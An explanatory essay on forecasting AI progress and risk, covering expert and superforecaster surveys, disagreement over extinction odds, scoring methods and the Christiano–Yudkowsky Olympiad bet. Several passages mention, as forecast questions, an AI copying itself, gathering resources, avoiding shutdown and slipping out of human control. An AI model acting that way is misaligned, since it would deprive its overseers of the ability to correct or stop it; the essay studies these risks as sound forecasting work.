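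The scenarios also hide some disagreement about AI. The rapid one has no upper limit, so one person might imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines AI far beyond any human. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the written explanations suggested that people understood the scenarios in similar ways. The problem is more serious for the 2050 forecasts. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so the calculation counts any disagreement about AI progress between 2030 and 2050 as disagreement about the economy.

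The result also describes disagreement among economists, and doesn't explain why they differ from the AI Futures Project. Economists and the project clearly disagree about AI. The project gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, while economists gave 14% to a scenario that is in some ways less extreme and has over two more years to happen.

### Will advanced AI cause human extinction?

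The XPT's participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The experts' median is about eight times as high, a difference that might greatly change how much a government spends on the risk.

People who expect AGI sooner don't necessarily expect it to be more dangerous. LEAP's superforecasters now give a slightly earlier date than its experts, but 70% of them expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Many people also hold mixed views. In the Expert Survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

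The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views, to find the source of the disagreement. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For about eight weeks in spring 2023, they read each other's arguments, debated and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

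| Group | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

These figures are medians, and "catastrophe" here means human extinction or something comparably bad. The groups ended at odds of about 1 to 4 and 1 to 830. Few arguments or news stories are strong enough to move a sceptic all the way to the other group's view, because that would take evidence about 200 times as likely in a world where the catastrophe is coming as in one where it isn't.

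The participants found questions that mattered to both sides. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20.

The sceptics and the worried group started from different assumptions. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that anyone who predicted human extinction within decades needed very strong evidence. The worried group began with the precedent of humans, a more intelligent species whose arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The organisers also considered whether the sceptics had misunderstood the arguments or knew too little about AI, but neither explanation fitted well after weeks of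 discussion. Forecasts of the next few years explained little of the disagreement.

Each assumption supports a reasonable argument. Extinction is an extreme outcome, because an AI would have to kill people everywhere, including in remote places, before anyone stopped it. People have survived wars, famines and plagues, and would probably react to smaller disasters first. On the other side, none of those dangers could make plans, so surviving them is weak evidence that people would survive an opponent that can. If AI systems become much more capable than people and nobody knows how to control them reliably, the worried group can reasonably doubt that people would stay in charge.

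The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come.

### Would AI research speed itself up?

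The argument for fast change relies on feedback. If AI can do AI research, each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each one makes research 30% faster. The next takes 4.6 months, the one after that 3.6, and so on. The times add up to

6 × (1 + 1/1.3 + 1/1.3² + …) = 6 × 1.3/0.3 = 26 months,

however many generations there are. Nobody expects endless progress in 26 months, because physical limits would intervene. But the example shows how a modest speedup, repeated, could fit what would have been decades of research into a few years. People who expect this can also point to evidence that it has begun, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

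If each improvement is also 30% harder to find than the last, every generation takes six months and the pace never increases. Research in many fields does get harder as people make the easy discoveries. The outcome therefore depends on which effect is stronger, and a small difference between them has large consequences after several generations.

Bottlenecks could also slow the feedback. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making the other half ten times faster only cuts the total to 55% of the original (0.5 + 0.05), a 1.8-fold speedup. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a shortage of training data might delay progress. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because a simple model might leave out something important.

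The economists also argue that change would be slow even if AI research does speed itself up. Businesses needed decades to reorganise around electricity and personal computers before productivity rose noticeably. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Many economists doubt that a rich country could keep growing at 10% or more a year, because none ever has.

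Forecasters who expect high growth think that AI could weaken some of these constraints. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), those in the top fifth often predicted scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the other problems. A sufficiently capable AI might also design its own infrastructure and teach businesses how to use it, which electricity couldn't do. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists may also have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey showed them charts of historical growth as they answered.

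## Can short-run accuracy show whose long-run forecast to trust?

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, so it would help if accuracy over the past few years showed whose forecasts to trust. The XPT's organisers planned from the start to test part of this idea. Once it could settle 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

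### What the XPT can and can't rule out

If the most and least accurate forecasters give similar estimates, relying on the most accurate ones barely changes the answer. But nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 were good, so accuracy over two or three years could still be related to accuracy over 80.

The tournament was also too small to detect a moderate link between accuracy and views on risk. About 110 people stayed to the end. With that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, and luck in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller. If r is the true correlation between skill and a view, and R is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, then

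measured correlation ≈ r × √R.

If the true correlation is 0.3 but, for illustration, only 30% of the variation in scores comes from skill, the measured correlation will be about 0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16, which is not significant. In the Good Judgment Project, skill accounted for about 65% of the variation, judging by how closely forecasters' scores in one year matched their scores in the next. The figure for the XPT is probably well below that, because few questions had resolved and the participants were similar in skill.

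Most of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI. A forecaster could score well overall by doubting, for example, that green hydrogen would become cheap, which has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but the main ones were few and their outcomes were correlated.

The experts were more accurate about AI than the superforecasters and more worried about it, but their accuracy does not show that their estimate of the extinction risk is better. Someone can correctly predict how fast AI will learn mathematics and still misjudge whether people will be able to control it. When worried experts and sceptics later spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement, their forecasts of the next few years explained little of it.

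More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. The Institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of the long-term risks.

### Forecasts that have had decades to come true

A more direct test is to grade old long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried this for Open Philanthropy with forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them.

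Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from age 15. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so someone who was right half the time could have been 90% sure of each forecast or only 50% sure. There was usually no simple baseline to show how hard the questions had been. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous exercises had ever gone back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

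Because of these problems, most of the historical record can't show whether long-range forecasting is possible. The best exception comes from Tetlock's project on expert political judgment. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, confirmed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

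| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Specialists | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score from giving every case the same probability, the rate at which the event actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of this baseline. They had given an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialist knowledge didn't help at any horizon, and everyone's errors grew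 about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

The nuclear specialists were ahead in the short run and stayed ahead for 25 years, which is the best evidence so far that an early advantage can last. It is still weak evidence. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and India and Pakistan did so in the same year. The three horizons also overlap, so Pakistan's tests in 1998 counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997, and anyone who expected them scored well on all three.

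Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a realistic chance of success, and they warn that the period was calm. AI has been changing quickly, and few people in 1997 or even 2017 would have known which questions about it to ask.

AI forecasters might eventually provide a faster test. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast them. If this worked, researchers could score thousands of long-range forecasts at once. But the scores would measure the AI's long-range accuracy, which may differ from people's.

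### The Olympiad wager

Early results can still shift trust from one forecaster to another if both have stated their forecasts. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. In early 2022 they published forecasts of whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Google's and OpenAI's models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

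To work out how far this should shift an observer's trust, multiply the odds by the ratio of the two forecasts:

new odds = old odds × (Yudkowsky's probability ÷ Christiano's probability).

Yudkowsky gave AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had trusted both equally should move from 50–50 to 67–33. This doubles the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. That is about an eighth of a bit and would have moved the observer only to 52–48. The evidence for Christiano would have been much weaker because both forecasters had thought gold unlikely.

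Christiano had also written that if AI met the challenge, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with enormous effects on the world, from 25% to 40%. He might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds. He added that he would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. The 2025 result fit this weaker case, since the models failed on the hardest problem.

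Before the result, a reader objected that one bit was far too much credit, because neither man had studied the question carefully. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. He had also pointed out that one of the four contests might well have easy problems, and the 2025 problems were unusually easy for AI. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had known this in advance, both would have given gold a higher chance, perhaps 25% and 40%, and the ratio between their forecasts would have been only 1.6.

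The same medal is stronger evidence about the two groups in the XPT, because their forecasts were further apart in relative terms. The experts gave gold a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. An observer who started at 50–50 on which group to trust would move to 79–21 in the experts' favour. That trust applies to forecasts of AI progress in mathematics, and extends to the groups' views on extinction only as far as those views depend on the same beliefs about AI.

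### Which questions can separate two views?

If two people give an event the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the outcome gives no reason to trust one over the other, however dramatic it is. The next table shows how far a result would move an observer who starts at 50–50 between them.

| First person's forecast | Second person's forecast | Trust in the second if it happens | Trust in the second if it doesn't | Average shift |
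|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 8% | 16% | 67% | 48% | 4 points |
| 1% | 9% | 90% | 48% | 4 points |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 30 points |

The last column weights each shift by how likely the observer thinks it is. For someone who starts at 50–50, it always equals half the gap between the two forecasts. The 1% and 9% are the XPT superforecasters' and experts' median forecasts for AGI by 2030. If AGI arrives by then, that will be strong evidence for the experts. If it doesn't, which is more likely under either forecast, the observer's view will hardly change.

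Forecasts of nuclear war show how little we can learn from a period without an attack about whose long-run forecast to trust. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also collected forecasts of whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11% and the others 18%. No such attack happened, an outcome to which the specialists had given an 89% chance and the others 82%, a ratio of only 1.09 in the specialists' favour. The two groups' forecasts were almost the same for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%), so even complete trust in the specialists would hardly change the long-range forecast. A nuclear attack before 2007 would have put the others ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against 0.85 for the specialists.

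Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding questions on which they clearly disagreed. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found none that would settle the matter in time. Christiano offered a 25% probability of four consecutive years of automation-driven economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then the winnings would be worthless.

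Several results can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. Seven results that each favour the same forecaster by 2 to 1 would move even odds to 128 to 1. If one strong model beat seven AI benchmarks in the same month, the odds would move much less because those results are not independent.

### Asking what would change people's minds

Conditional questions can help identify which near-term results would be informative. Forecasters estimate the probability of a distant or disputed event, then estimate it again assuming that a nearer event happens. If two groups' estimates move closer together under that assumption, the nearer event would settle much of their disagreement.

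METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. The disputed event was a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects would cut the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians from 12 points to 2.5. Both medians would rise, but nearly all of the movement would come from the superforecasters. The experts' median may barely change because they already expected such results, or because individual experts moved in opposite directions.

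Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, would move neither group much. Many participants already expected AI to reach that level by 2027, and an expected result can't be big news. If someone gives the disputed event probability P and the nearer one probability Q, then

probability of the disputed event, given the nearer one ≤ P/Q.

If a person's forecast starts at 8% and they are 90% sure AI will pass the day-long test, their forecast can therefore rise to at most 8.9% if AI passes. Some participants also thought the benchmark left out the novelty and open-ended planning that real research needs.

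The pilot could not have settled what faster progress would do to the world. Participants also forecast four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when assuming that progress sped up threefold or even tenfold, but a gap remained. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst. The pilot had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so these medians could easily change in a larger study.

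Conditional questions can also reveal disagreements that don't show in a single probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of building a bomb. The other puts those chances at 90% and 20%. If the regime survived, the first person's forecast would rise to 90% and the second's to 20%.

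However, people may not change their minds as they said they would. After an AI completes a month-long project, a sceptic can decide that the project was too easy. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps make "reputational bets", in which they state in advance what they expect a jointly designed study to find and how much each result would change their views. Outside reviewers would then mark down anyone who backed out without a testable reason. This would make evasion more embarrassing, but reviewers would still have to judge which excuses are fair.

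Conditional forecasts pose a different problem when people use them to choose policies. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a law requiring face masks in a pandemic. A forecaster may believe that masks save lives and still expect more deaths if the law passes, because governments are more likely to pass it when many people are dying. Similarly, a forecaster might expect more AI accidents in a world with strict AI laws. This doesn't matter for choosing between two forecasters, because an event can be a useful sign of an outcome without causing it. But it matters a great deal when governments use conditional questions to compare their options, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends. Karger and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with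 everything else unchanged. Nobody can observe the answer, so the question needs a different kind of scoring.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is one such method. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If you believe the other group is careful and honest, your best guess at its median is your best guess at the truth. The XPT used this kind of reward for questions about the distant future.

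Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 with questions about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID cases, all due to resolve within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy, the second for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third received prizes at random. The groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average (lower is better). Rewarding closeness to the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both worked better than random prizes. When the researchers scored people's full ranges instead of their central forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel (p = 0.03).

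Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants were predicting people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves. The method normally requires people to predict their equals, which would have given them less reason to look for the truth. The experiment also tested only whether the reward makes people try, so it can't show that a panel's consensus about 2100 is any good.

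The method cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all the superforecasters underestimate AI, the person who predicts their median best will underestimate it too. A forecaster who knows better loses money by saying so. Someone who had seen GPT-4's unpublished test results in 2022, for instance, would have done best to report what people without that information would say. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make such secrets rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. That calculation suits an obscure article that anyone might find, but the whole team will probably miss results that a company keeps secret.

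Forecasters may also settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each agreement is stable because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. The three will settle on the careful answer if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful modelling, and that people who do it reach the same answer. People who disagree about AI risk after weeks of study don't meet the second condition.

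Friends on opposite teams could also coordinate their answers. Lehmann describes an earlier experiment on a related method, in which participants who earned more by matching each other soon coordinated on false reports, while those on fixed pay were more truthful. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet.

Ordinary proper scoring can still work if someone may eventually check the answer. If the chance of a check is one in ten, a forecaster still gets the best expected score by being honest, although the incentive is only a tenth as strong. This could work for questions that are expensive to settle. It fails for human extinction because the organisers can pay only if people survive, so a forecaster who cares only about the prize will report a 0% risk, whatever they believe.

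### Leaving the answer to a later panel

Some questions will have an answer, but nobody can write good enough rules today for determining it. Organisers can instead appoint people to decide later, as LEAP does for AGI. In the METR pilot, an imagined panel of experts would use benchmarks and an assessment of economic value to decide when two AI models built in different ways were equally capable. In principle a human judge can settle almost any vague forecast, though Muehlhauser notes that this can be prohibitively expensive.

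A panel can also be wrong, and its mistakes matter most for rare events. Suppose a panel reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not AGI has arrived. A person who gives AGI a 1% chance should expect the panel to announce it with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8%. For a person who gives AGI a 9% chance, the figure is 17.2%. AGI's arrival would support the second person's forecast over the first's by 9 to 1, but the panel's announcement would support it by only 1.6 to 1, because both people should expect most such announcements to be false alarms.

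If the organisers choose panellists who share the forecasters' assumptions, the panel can make the same mistake as the forecasters, which will make the forecasts look accurate. Choosing panellists from rival camps would help, but the verdict may then depend on how many come from each camp.
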